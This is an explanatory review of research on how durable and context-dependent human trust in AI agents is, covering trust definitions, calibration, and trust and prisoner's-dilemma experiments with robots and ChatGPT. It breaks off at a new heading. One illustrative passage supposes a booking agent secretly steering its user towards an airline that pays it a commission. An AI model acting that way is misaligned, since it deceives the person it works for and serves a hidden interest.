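# How durable and context-dependent is human trust in AI agents?

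## What trust in an AI agent means and how it can last or vary

Researchers in psychology, economics and human factors engineering (the study of how people work with machines) investigate trust in AI agents. In the broad sense, an AI agent is an AI system that a person deals with as a partner, adviser or delegate. In a narrower sense, it is one that uses tools to act, for instance by sending email, spending money or running code. Researchers want to know when people trust such systems, whether the systems deserve it and what people do as a result. They also want to know whether the trust lasts and whether someone who trusts an AI in one setting will trust it in another.

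In the 1970s, the engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested that trust might govern how people work with automation much as it governs how they work with each other. In the following decades, experimenters studied when operators of simulated plants handed control of the pumps to an automatic controller. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) brought this work together. Psychologists and economists have since added experiments on algorithms that give forecasts and advice, and more recently on chatbots. These groups use "trust" to mean different things, which explains some of the apparent conflicts between their findings.

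### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most later work starts from a definition in management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control it. Under this definition, neither taking a risk nor finding someone predictable is enough for trust. A farmer who plants a crop and hopes for rain takes a risk but trusts nobody, since the weather is not a party. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but employees trust that boss less for it.

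Willingness is also different from action. In the model of Mayer and colleagues, a person weighs trust against the risk they perceive in the situation, and takes the risk only if their trust is greater. Behaviour alone therefore does not show how much someone trusts. Someone who lets an AI agent send a routine email but not sign a contract may trust it equally in both cases but see more risk in the contract.

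Lee and See define trust in machines as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as the behaviour. A person's beliefs about a system shape this attitude, which in turn shapes an intention to act. The person acts on that intention only if circumstances, such as the time available, allow it. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes actual trustworthiness, the properties that make a system worth trusting, from perceived trustworthiness, a person's judgement of those properties.

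Suppose Anna is considering letting an AI agent book a flight with her credit card. From the good things she has heard, she judges it able and honest, and this judgement is its perceived trustworthiness. Trust is her willingness to let it buy a non-refundable ticket without checking first, and reliance is actually letting it do so. The agent's actual trustworthiness includes how often it books the right flight at the fare it quoted. Any of these can change without the others. The agent may mix up day and month in one booking out of thirty without Anna knowing. She may think it able and still not want to hand over her card. She may hand it over against her better judgement because the fare expires in ten minutes, or trust the agent completely but book by hand because her employer forbids agents.

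Researchers have found gaps between reported trust and behaviour in both directions. Everett and colleagues cite studies in which people say they trust a system but then do not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural experiment in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements by about the same amount after advice from either. One widely used scale for trust in automation also mixes perceived trustworthiness with trust, because its score combines items such as "The system is reliable" and "I am confident in the system".

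### Performance trust and moral trust

Mayer and colleagues say people judge trustworthiness by three qualities: ability, benevolence (wishing the trustor well) and integrity (keeping to principles the trustor accepts). In their example, a well-meaning mentor who does not know the company can harm a protégé, and a protégé would be unwise to confess mistakes to a brilliant mentor who feels no attachment to them. Lee and See adapted the list for machines: performance (what the automation does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it).

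Everett and colleagues divide trust more coarsely, into performance trust, which is confidence that the system is able and reliable, and moral trust, which is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. They think sincerity matters more now that chatbots have a reputation for "lying" to users. If Anna's agent reliably finds good fares but steers her towards an airline that pays it a commission, she can lose moral trust in it while still trusting its performance. The relative importance of the two seems to depend on the system. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues cite, covering 20 AI systems, both predicted overall trust, but performance was the stronger predictor for systems such as Google Maps, and morality for systems such as autonomous killer drones.

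The division bears on how long trust lasts. Lee and See argue that trust is more robust when it has several supports than when it has only one, and that people who understand an agent's motives will tolerate more than people who have only seen it perform. Much of the evidence comes from relationships between people, so it is better to treat this as a hypothesis for AI.

### The objection that people can only rely on machines

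Some philosophers argue that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. In their view, trusting someone means expecting more than regular behaviour, and the trustee must be capable of good will or of answering to a commitment. People rely on a chair to hold their weight, but a chair can't make a commitment, and these philosophers argue that AI systems also lack the relevant motives. Thomas Metzinger called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", and *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (Freiman, 2022) traces the roots of that objection through decades of philosophical work on trust. Critics also worry that calling machines trustworthy can shift responsibility from the company that built the product to the product itself.

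Everett and colleagues reply that even if the philosophers are right about what trust is, the psychology would still stand, because people treat AI systems as things one can trust or distrust. They cite a preprint in which participants thought it made sense to say one trusts an AI, but not the moon or a number. "I trust the moon" is easy to reject, however. *Keep Trusting*, a philosophical defence of applying the concept to AI, concedes that trust and reliance are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech and that it makes sense to say one trusts one's scale, so intuitions about such sentences cannot settle much.

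Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they thought was another operator, but was in fact the same controller. Trust in both fell quickly when the controller performed badly. Participants who thought they were working with a person delegated more when they believed that they themselves were seen as untrustworthy, but this belief did not affect how much participants delegated to the machine. People therefore do trust machines in a recognisable sense, but without the mutual awareness that comes with trusting a person.

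The objection also suggests a test. A lie should reduce people's confidence in an AI more than an equally harmful mistake would if they extend moral trust to it, but not if they merely rely on it, as they do on a scale.

### Dispositional, situational and learned trust

A person's trust at a given moment has several sources, some of which change faster than others. In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies and sorted the findings into three layers.

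Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, before any experience with a particular system. It overlaps only partly with trust in other people. Everett and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.45 between the two in England, so each accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the other. They report weaker correlations in Germany and Singapore.

Situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment. *Trust in automated vehicles* gives overtaking, weather, light and the driver's self-confidence as examples. A driver may let the car steer on a dry road at noon but take over in the rain.

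Learned trust comes from experience with the system or knowledge about it. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* divides it into initial learned trust, which a person has before using the system, and dynamic learned trust, which forms during use. Initial learned trust can be high. Lee and See describe operators who had a high level of faith in a controller before they had seen it do anything, because they had read a description of its purpose.

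Mayer and colleagues expect a person's disposition to trust to matter most when they have little information about the trustee. In their model, a good outcome raises the trustor's view of the trustee's ability, benevolence or integrity, a bad one lowers it, and the revised view affects the next decision. An experiment that shifts people's trust for an hour may have changed only situational trust, and a survey about "AI" in general may mostly measure disposition.

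### Four meanings of "durable"

The claim that trust in AI is durable can mean at least four things, each of which needs its own evidence.

Durability can mean that trust *stays level when nothing happens*. To test this, researchers have to measure the same people again after weeks or months. Surveys that draw a fresh sample each year track only the average, which can stay flat while half the population comes to trust AI more and the other half less. A correlation between two waves shows whether people keep their rank order, but not whether everyone has moved up together. For comparison, a standard questionnaire on trust in other people, which Lee and See discuss, correlates at 0.56 with itself after seven months. Part of the shortfall is noise in the questionnaire, whose internal consistency is 0.76. Dividing 0.56 by 0.76 gives a rough figure of 0.74 for the disposition itself, so even general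 trust in people drifts a little. With AI, the condition "nothing happens" is hard to meet because developers keep changing the product. Everett and colleagues note that much of the research they review measured people only once, and they call for studies over time.

Durability can mean that trust *resists brief attempts to change it*. The natural test is a randomised experiment in a single sitting, in which some participants get a warning, an explanation or a persuasive message and others do not. If the groups end up with similar levels of trust, either the trust was firm or the attempt to change it was weak, and one such experiment cannot show which. If the levels differ, only a later measurement can show whether the change lasted.

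Or it can mean that trust *survives errors*, or that it *recovers afterwards*. These come apart easily. One user's trust may halve after a mistake and be back within twenty tasks, while another's drops by a tenth and stays there. To measure survival, experimenters plant an error at a known point and compare people who saw it with people who did not. To measure recovery they must also keep the task going, with the AI performing well again. Lee and See report that a first-order differential equation can describe how operators' trust changes over time. The simplest equation of that kind is

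$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T^{*} - T}{\tau}$$

where T is current trust, T* is the level that the system's present performance would support, and τ is a time constant. Once the system works properly again, the gap between T and T* shrinks to about 37% of its size in each stretch of time τ. A large τ makes trust slow to fall and equally slow to return.

The equation assumes that the user keeps observing the system. An operator who has returned to manual control cannot see how the automatic controller would have performed, and Lee and See suggest this as one reason trust does not fully recover after a machine improves. An experiment that requires participants to keep using an AI may therefore find more recovery than would occur in ordinary life, where people can stop using it.

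### What can vary with context

Mayer and colleagues wrote that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete until one adds "trust them to do what?" Everett and colleagues add that, for AI, one must also ask which AI. Trust may differ by domain, such as medicine or hiring, and by task within a domain. For example, a patient may accept an AI's reading of a scan but not its advice on whether to operate. Trust may also depend on the country and on whether the AI acts as a partner, adviser or delegate.

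Surveys can compare many domains cheaply, but respondents who prefer healthcare AI to hiring AI may have different products in mind. An experiment can hold the system and its accuracy fixed and vary only the task. To study carryover, the effect of beliefs formed in one task on expectations in the next, researchers have to move the same person between tasks. Mayer and colleagues expect judgements of ability to carry over poorly between dissimilar tasks. Lee and See report a similar result from the simulated plants, where a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

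The effect of an AI's role on trust is harder to isolate, because studies of different roles tend to measure trust differently. Economists who study AI as a partner often use the trust game, in which one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the other player decides how much to return. Those who study AI as an adviser measure how far people move towards its advice. If two such studies get different results, the reason may be the role, the stakes or the measure. Comparisons between countries have a similar weakness. Everett and colleagues cite a systematic review in which average trust ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia, and they warn that the samples, the way people answer questionnaires and the meaning of the questions may all differ between countries.

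Every method of studying trust in AI agents has limits. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) says that laboratory and online studies can isolate causes but questions how far their results apply in other settings. Field experiments come closer to natural behaviour, but each depends on one population, organisation or platform. Records of everyday use show what people let an agent do, but they can't distinguish trust from convenience or deadline pressure.

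### Why lasting trust is not always good trust

In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours. The crew did not intervene because they kept trusting the system. Lee and See contrast this with the opposite failure in paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

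Both are failures of calibration, the match between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. Lee and See define calibration in terms of trust, calling it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capabilities and distrust when it falls short. They add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust separates good systems from bad. Someone whose trust ratings range only from 6 to 7 out of 10, across systems that succeed anywhere from half the time to nearly always, has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the system, or its performance at a particular time. A well-calibrated user of an AI agent would therefore look fickle by some of the tests above, because they would trust the agent less after an update that made it worse, more after one that made it better, and differently from one task to the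 next.

Irlenbusch adds that an observer cannot tell whether trust is calibrated from use or delegation alone, without evidence of how well the system performs. Even with that evidence, a person who turns down an accurate AI has not necessarily misjudged it. Some people refuse because they think a human should make the decision.

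## One-shot trust games with a machine as partner

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995. Researchers have since run it with robots, simple programs and chatbots as the trustee, the player who receives the money. In the one-shot version, the pair plays only once. The trustor, who sends the money, has no record of the trustee's past behaviour and cannot reward or punish the trustee later, so the game measures trust at a first encounter.

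### How the game works

Suppose the trustor, Ben, starts with 100 points. He sends 40 and keeps 60. The experimenter triples the 40, so the trustee receives 120 and can return any part of it. If the trustee returns 60, Ben ends with 60 + 60 = 120 points and the trustee with 60. Both are then better off than if Ben had sent nothing. If the trustee returns nothing, Ben is left with 60.

A trustor who starts with E, sends x and gets back a fraction r of the tripled sum ends with

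$$E - x + 3rx = E + (3r - 1)x$$

Sending therefore increases the trustor's earnings only if more than a third of the tripled sum comes back. In Ben's case r is one half, so each point he sends brings him a net gain of half a point. A trustor who cared only about average earnings would send everything if he expected more than a third back, and nothing if he expected less. Many people send an amount in between, so they must care about other things too.

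In the simplest economic theory, trustors send nothing because they foresee that a selfish trustee would keep it all. But in a meta-analysis of trust games between people, Johnson and Mislin (2011) found that trustors send about half of what they have. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (Yan, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) cites the same meta-analysis as showing that trustees return 37.2% of what they receive. At that rate, a trustor gains an average of about 12 cents on each dollar sent.

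Many online experiments use a simpler version in which the trustor either trusts or does not. Researchers at the London School of Economics used one in *In bot we trust?* (2023). If the trustor declines, both players get 30 credits. If the trustor trusts, the trustee chooses between giving each player 70 credits and taking 100 while leaving the trustor with nothing. Trusting earns the trustor more on average than declining if the chance of a fair trustee is above 30/70, or about 43%. A binary choice shows only whether a trustor's confidence in the trustee is above or below their own threshold, so someone who is 50% sure of the trustee may make the same choice as someone who is 95% sure. The threshold also changes with the payoffs, which differ between experiments, so the shares of people who trust cannot be compared directly across experiments.

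### What changes when the trustee is a machine

A robot cannot spend the money it keeps, so the prediction that a selfish trustee keeps everything makes little sense for a machine. The trustor instead has to guess how someone programmed it. Experimenters must also decide who gets the money the machine keeps and what to tell participants about this.

*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, a review of more than 160 experiments on cooperation with machines, found that the studies differed drastically in what the machine earned and what participants knew about it. In 132 of 160 studies, according to *In bot we trust?*, the instructions did not mention whether the machine earned anything. In the dictator game, where one player decides how much to give another, people gave almost twice as much to a machine when they knew that a human would receive its earnings as when they were told nothing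 about those earnings. *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the same research, attributes this difference to convenient beliefs, meaning that people who know nothing about the machine's earnings assume whatever favours themselves.

*In bot we trust?* reports an experiment in which all 539 participants were trustees. Each was told that the trustor, either a human or a bot, had trusted them, and then chose between 70 credits each and 100 for themselves. The main result was that 58% chose the fair split when the trustor was human, against 42% when it was a bot. Participants did not know whether the bot earned money, and some may have reasoned that taking 100 credits from a program hurt nobody. Their general attitudes towards AI did not explain their choices.

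The experiment measured how people treat a machine that has relied on them, not how much they trust it. It replicates earlier work by Karpus and colleagues (2021), in which participants trusted an AI about as much as they trusted a person but exploited the AI's trust more often.

Participants also need some idea of how the machine decides. If they know that a robot copies the choices of earlier human players, they are in effect trusting those people. If they hear only that it is "an artificial intelligence", they have to guess how it decides from films, news and software they have used.

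### Separating trust from risk-taking, altruism and dislike of betrayal

Two trustors who expect the same return may still send different amounts. One may enjoy gambling or want their partner to have something, while the other may dread being cheated. Experimenters use control games to separate these motives.

In the dictator game, the recipient cannot give anything back, so the giver has no hope of a return. People may be more generous when each dollar they give up becomes three for someone else, so for a fair comparison with the trust game, the experimenter should triple the gift here too, as in the instructions in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024). If Ben sends $6 in the trust game and gives $2 in the tripled dictator game, about $4 of the $6 depends on his hope of getting money back.

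With machines, the two games do seem to measure different things. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) had 730 people play both games with the same bots, pictured as anything from machine-like to human-like. The amounts a person sent in the two games were only weakly correlated (0.26 at most). In a further experiment with 150 people, the researchers kept the picture constant and changed the description. Participants gave more in the dictator game to a robot described as able to feel pain, and sent more in the trust game to one described as able to plan its actions and control itself. So people were not just being nice to the bots when they sent money in the trust game. However, the dictator game in this study did not triple the gift, so subtracting one amount from the other would not give a clean measure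 of trust.

Experimenters can separate trust from a taste for risk by letting chance decide the outcome instead of a trustee. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser did this in *Trust, risk and betrayal* (2004) to measure betrayal aversion, the extra reluctance to risk a loss when another person would choose to inflict it, compared with risking the same loss by bad luck. In a game of this type, both players get $10 if the trustor declines. If the trustor trusts, both get $15 when the trustee is fair; otherwise the trustor gets $8 and the trustee $22. The experimenter asks how likely a fair outcome must be for the trustor to accept the risk.

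Someone who cared only about average earnings would accept any chance of the better outcome above 2/7, or 29%. Suppose Ben demands 40% when a lottery decides the outcome and 50% when a person does. His caution about risk explains the rise from 29% to 40%, and betrayal aversion explains the rise from 40% to 50%. Because Ben states the odds he would require, not the odds he expects, his opinion of other people should not affect his answer. If the lottery also pays a second person, altruism cancels out of the comparison. Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that people demanded better odds from a person than from a lottery.

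Using a machine as trustee is another way to remove betrayal from the game, provided that people do not feel betrayed by machines. Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo (2025), in *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, compared a human trustee with a machine that made the same choices as humans with the same probability. They checked that the switch did not change participants' beliefs about others' behaviour or their feelings about unknown odds, and even after controlling for both, they found less trust in the human than in the machine. Software that reads facial expressions also detected more anger while participants were deciding whether to trust a human. Delle Foglie and colleagues conclude that betrayal aversion reduces trust in people. This is plausible, but their estimate is whatever remains after the controls, so it would also include the effects of any other difference between facing a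 person and facing a machine. Altruism towards the human trustee, however, should have increased trust in the human.

### Robots and computers as trustees

Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2018) made the closest comparison from before chatbots in *Trust in Humans and Robots*. They recruited 387 people, mostly undergraduates, and gave each trustor $10 of real money. Some trustors played with a human. Others played with a "robot", a computer program that drew its response at random from what human trustees had returned after receiving the same amount. In a third group, the same program played on behalf of a passive participant, who kept whatever the program did not return. The experimenters explained the setup to participants and quizzed them on it.

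On average, trustors sent $6.01 to the human, $6.11 to the robot and $6.18 to the robot with a human beneficiary. The two robots differed only in whether a person gained from the transfer, so the 7-cent difference between them estimates altruism. The human and the robot with a beneficiary both affected another person's earnings, but only the human could betray the trustor, so the 17-cent difference between them estimates betrayal aversion. Both estimates are close to zero, but each group had only 71 to 85 trustors, whose transfers varied a great deal, so the margin of error on each is about a dollar in either direction. A modest amount of betrayal aversion, of the kind that Delle Foglie and colleagues report, could easily go undetected.

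Schniter and colleagues had predicted equal transfers because participants in all three groups could make money and find out how trustworthy their fellow students were. The main limit on the result is that the machine copied people. Participants did not mind a machine carrying out the decision in that case, but the experiment does not show how much they would send to a machine that followed its own rules.

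Oksanen, Savela and colleagues (2020), in *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, told participants much less. In April 2019 they asked 1,077 Americans on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to imagine having $1,000 in a trust game. They called the opponent either "Michael" or "jdrx894" and described it as a robot, as an artificial intelligence or not at all. The table gives the average amounts participants said they would send.

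| Description of the opponent | "Michael" | "jdrx894" |
|---|---|---|
| None | $416 | $489 |
| A robot | $460 | $540 |
| An artificial intelligence | $455 | $493 |

The description made no statistically significant difference, but the name did. A partner named "jdrx894" got $507 on average, while one named "Michael" got $444. Oksanen and colleagues had expected the opposite on both counts. They suggest that people may regard other humans as more selfish than they are, or that a male name may have put some participants off.

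These numbers are hard to interpret. No opponent ever returned any money, and the money was imaginary, so generosity cost participants nothing. The researchers did not check whether participants had noticed the description or understood how to earn the most. They also did not tell participants that the opponent without a description was human, and participants could well have taken "jdrx894" for a bot. The study therefore shows that adding the word "robot" or "artificial intelligence" did not deter people, but it does not compare trust in machines with trust in people.

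Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, had 162 students in Pisa play a binary trust game face to face with one of three trustees: a lifelike humanoid robot called FACE, a loudspeaker box running the same software, or an actress. If the student declined to trust, both players got €5. If the student trusted, the trustee could either keep €14 and leave the student with nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that gave the student a five-in-six chance of €12. Before the student chose, the trustee spoke a sentence that either did or did not include a promise to roll the die.

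Students trusted the humanoid 80% of the time, the box 77% and the actress 60%. This may not mean that people trust machines more than humans, because the actress wore the robot's wig and clothes, kept her face still and could say only the robot's lines. She was also the only person in that role, for 48 students, so the result may reflect something about her.

A promise made no significant difference for any of the three trustees overall. Among students who rated the actress as very human-like, 86% trusted her after a promise and 53% without one. For the humanoid the same comparison gave 100% and 85%, and for the box there was practically no difference. This would fit the idea that a promise carries weight only if it comes from someone who might mind breaking it. The evidence is thin, however. These subgroups had between 10 and 15 people, and the difference for the humanoid was not significant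 at the usual 5% level even in a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach. Students also gave their ratings after they had played, so deciding to trust the robot may have made it seem more human to them. (Experiments that randomly vary how warm or human-like a chatbot appears are a better test of that.)

This experiment also shows how little a trustor may know about a machine. Students were told that the robot decided by its own rules and not at random. Its software adjusted a "mood" variable in response to the student's behaviour. The robot rolled the die if the mood was positive and kept the money if it was negative, but it chose at random if the mood was exactly neutral. Trusting a trustee that rolls half the time yields 0.5 × 5/6 × €12 = €5 on average, the same amount a student could get by declining.

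### Language models as trustees

Unlike these robots, language models are familiar to many participants, who have used one and have some opinion of it. In the largest experiment of this kind, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people in the United Kingdom play five economic games, including a binary trust game. ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for another participant, but that participant received the money, so a person always stood to gain or lose.

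Each player of the trust game started with 5 units of experimental currency, which the researchers later converted into pounds. The trustor could send 2 units, which became 6, and the trustee could return anything from 0 to 6. About 1,900 participants made two decisions as trustor, one that applied if a human decided for the trustee and one that applied if ChatGPT did. They trusted the human 74% of the time and ChatGPT 62% of the time.

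Beliefs probably explain part of the gap. Over the five games, participants expected less kindness from ChatGPT than from a person, and they rated AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative. Familiarity did not seem to help, since the nearly half of participants who had used ChatGPT before reacted to it in much the same way as the rest. Having the other participant first personalise the model by answering seven questions about their own preferences did not help either. When participants did not know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved as if it were a human, even though they expected many others to let ChatGPT decide.

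The gap may not reflect prejudice, because ChatGPT returned little as trustee, and trustors earned less when it randomly replaced the human trustee. Participants were right to be more cautious with it, although they received no feedback between games and could not have learned this from experience. The model was the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, so neither its low returns nor people's expectations of it necessarily apply to the models of late 2026.

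The design may also have widened the gap, because participants saw the human and ChatGPT cases side by side, which encourages them to treat the two differently. In the experiment by Schniter and colleagues, each person faced only one kind of trustee.

As a group, participants in this experiment were wary of ChatGPT as the other player, but many were willing to let it decide for them whether to trust a stranger. When they could delegate the trustor's decision to ChatGPT, 51% did so if the other player would know about it, and 55% if the other player would not. Some may have done so for convenience, because delegating meant they did not have to justify their choice in writing.

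A more direct test would let people send money to the model itself, without another participant behind it. Livingston, Rankich and Shen registered such an experiment with ChatGPT in July 2024 (*Do people trust generative AI, and is it trustworthy?*). They planned for 360 people to play three rounds each with $10. They would instruct ChatGPT to return money as a rational, self-interested person would in one round and as someone who believes in fairness and reciprocity would in another, and leave the decision open in the remaining round. Comparing each person's transfers across the rounds would show how much trust depends on what people know about a model's instructions. The registry entry contains no results.

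Livingston and colleagues may also be too optimistic about how small an effect they could detect. They assumed that the amounts people send have a standard deviation of $1.20, based on the meta-analysis by Johnson and Mislin. But that figure measures how much average amounts vary between studies. Individuals vary far more, with a standard deviation of around $3 in the experiment by Schniter and colleagues. The smallest difference the registered design can detect between two sets of instructions should therefore be roughly 80 cents, not the 31 cents in the plan.

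### Whether the game measures trust in AI

People trusted ChatGPT less than a human in the British experiment, a robot about as much as a human in the American one with students, and machines more than humans in the two Italian ones. Much of this difference probably comes from what participants knew. Where the machine copied human choices, they had no reason to expect a worse return from it, so only the other motives could make them trust it more or less than a human. With ChatGPT they had to form their own expectations, and these were lower. The lower trust in the actress in Pisa may have had more to do with her than with people in general. None of these experiments supports a general claim that people trust machines more, or less, than they trust each other.

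The trust game comes close to Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust, because players make themselves vulnerable to what someone else does. Playing for real money also gives them a reason to act on their beliefs, which a questionnaire does not. Yan and colleagues argue that the game suits modern AI because someone who asks a language model for a literature review or investment advice also accepts a risk that the references may be invented or the advice overconfident.

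But Yan and colleagues themselves write that trust in AI mostly concerns whether the system is able and reliable, and much less whether it is honest or well-meaning. This weakens the comparison, because the trust game leaves out ability almost entirely. Any trustee can return half the money, so the trustor needs to judge whether the trustee will be fair. The game therefore mostly involves moral trust, whereas a person who lets an agent book a flight needs both moral trust and performance trust. Someone might send a chatbot all $10 and still doubt that it can book a flight for the right date.

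Sending money to a machine that has no use for it may also involve little moral trust, since the trustor may simply be estimating what the experimenter programmed it to return. A review by Chugunova and Sele (2020) of over 110 experiments found that people behave more rationally towards machines than towards other people and have fewer emotional and social responses to them. The amount sent to a machine would then be a purer measure of expected return than the amount sent to a human. Equal amounts also need not reflect equal trust, because betrayal aversion may lower the amount sent to a human, or altruism may raise it, without affecting the amount sent to a machine.

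Some evidence links choices in these games to wider attitudes. Oksanen and colleagues cite research in which people who report more trust in others also send more money. In the ChatGPT experiment, participants who considered AI trustworthy treated ChatGPT and a human more alike across the five games. But *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* says economic trust games capture only a narrow aspect of trust, because players express it through a few numerical choices with fixed payoffs. That seems right for games with machines. The one-shot game is good evidence of how fairly people expect an unfamiliar machine to divide money, mixed with their feelings about whoever gains or loses by it, but poor evidence of whether they would follow an AI's medical advice or let an agent run unsupervised.

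The one-shot game offers only a hint about how durable trust is. Schniter and colleagues asked participants about their emotions once they knew the outcome. Trustors who lost money were angrier the more they had lost, but this link was weaker with the robots than with the human, as was the link between a good return and gratitude. They suggest that people might therefore forgive an unreliable robot more easily than an unreliable person, but form a less productive partnership with a robot that is consistently fair. Participants played only once, so testing this requires games with several rounds.

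## Cooperation games and why low cooperation is not always distrust

In the trust game, one player moves first and the other responds, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. People often cooperate less with a machine than with a person in the prisoner's dilemma. They may defect because they distrust the machine, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to take advantage of it.

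### Two reasons to defect

The table shows the points in a version that *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used with human and AI partners. Ben's points come first, and each point is worth two cents.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ben cooperates | 70, 70 | 0, 100 |
| Ben defects | 100, 0 | 30, 30 |

Both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. But Ben always earns 30 more points by defecting: 100 instead of 70 if his partner cooperates, and 30 instead of 0 if his partner defects. If he cared only about points, he would defect whatever he expected his partner to do.

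Many people cooperate, so they must care about something else. Suppose Ben would feel bad about taking 100 points from a partner who had cooperated, and that this feeling is as unpleasant to him as losing g points. If he thinks his partner will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 70p to him, and defecting is worth

$$(100 - g)\,p + 30\,(1 - p) = 30 + 70p - gp$$

He therefore cooperates if gp is greater than 30. With a human partner, p might be 0.6 and g 60, so gp is 36 and Ben cooperates. With a machine, gp could fall to 24 in two ways. Ben may put the machine's chance of cooperating at only 40%, which is distrust. Or he may still put it at 60% but mind exploiting a machine less, which lowers g to 40. He defects in both cases, so his choice alone does not show whether he distrusts the machine.

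Experimenters can ask players what they expect their partner to do, and they can use games in which one of the two motives is absent. A trustee in the trust game already knows that the trustor has trusted them, so fear cannot explain keeping the money. In the Stag Hunt, players gain nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner. In the version that Karpus and colleagues used, both players get 100 points if both cooperate, a player who defects gets 50 whatever the other does, and a player who cooperates alone gets nothing. Ben's main reason to defect in this game is therefore doubt about whether his partner will cooperate.

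### Exploiting machines that people expect to cooperate

Karpus and colleagues recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk and had each play one game once, with either a human or an AI. They told participants that the AI was being developed to reason similarly to humans, and it did cooperate at the same rates as human players had.

In the trust game, which had 403 participants, 74% of trustors trusted a human and 78% trusted the AI. Among trustees whose partner had trusted them, 75% split the money fairly with a human, but only 34% did so with the AI. Beforehand, 79% of trustees had predicted that a human would trust them, and 83% had predicted that the AI would.

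In the prisoner's dilemma with 201 participants, 49% cooperated with a human and 36% with the AI. The gap in expectations was smaller and not statistically significant, with 59% predicting that a human would cooperate and 51% that the AI would. Among people who predicted cooperation, 71% cooperated with a human and 54% with the AI.

The reported counts allow a rough split of the 13-point gap. Among people who expected their partner to defect, about one in six cooperated anyway, whether the partner was human or AI. If people facing the AI had acted on their expectations as people facing a human did, about 45% would have cooperated. Lower expectations therefore account for about 4 of the 13 points, and greater willingness to exploit the AI accounts for the other 9. This split is imprecise because each group had only about 100 people, and the gap itself was significant only in a one-sided test.

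Better evidence comes from the game of Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players. A player who expects the other to defect earns more by cooperating, so distrust of the AI should have raised cooperation. Instead, 69% cooperated with a human and 56% with the AI. In the Stag Hunt, where players gain nothing by exploiting a cooperative partner, the rates were 86% and 80%, not a significant difference. The Stag Hunt result also counts against the idea that people simply want to beat machines, since defecting would have put them ahead of a cooperative partner.

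In follow-up experiments, the researchers told some participants that the AI earned money for the institution it represented and told others nothing about how it reasoned. Trustees still exploited the AI more than they exploited humans, but the effect in Chicken was weaker. The researchers also designed a game in which the partner first took a risk that could benefit only the participant. Afterwards, 43% of participants reciprocated when the partner was human and 22% when it was an AI. Those who exploited the AI felt less guilty than those who exploited a human.

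### The United States and Japan

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) examines whether people in Japan treat machines the same way Americans do. In the summer of 2021, the researchers recruited 600 people from a Japanese online job marketplace to play the same trust game and prisoner's dilemma, with translated instructions. They then compared the results with those of the 604 Americans who had played both games.

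| Role and country | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee, United States | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Trustee, Japan | 82% | 70% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 59% | 51% | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 48% | 45% | 41% | 42% |

Japanese trustees were somewhat less confident than American ones that the AI would trust them, yet far more of them shared the money when the AI did trust them. The researchers had predicted that people in Japan would also exploit the AI, though possibly less, but they found no significant exploitation there.

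The researchers calculated that their test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the small one they observed, so the result does not show that people in Japan never exploit machines. The difference between the countries is better supported, but it depends on the trust game and was not significant in the prisoner's dilemma alone. The researchers also use "culture" to mean only country of residence, so language or economic circumstances could explain the difference.

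Guilt may be part of the explanation. On a scale from 0 to 6, people in Japan who had exploited the AI reported an average guilt of 2.5, compared with 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a human reported 1.5. In the model above, g seems to be lower for machines than for humans in the United States but not in Japan. However, participants rated their guilt after playing, these averages exclude people who felt guilty enough to cooperate, and the link between guilt and exploitation is only a correlation.

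### When a person stands behind the machine, or play continues

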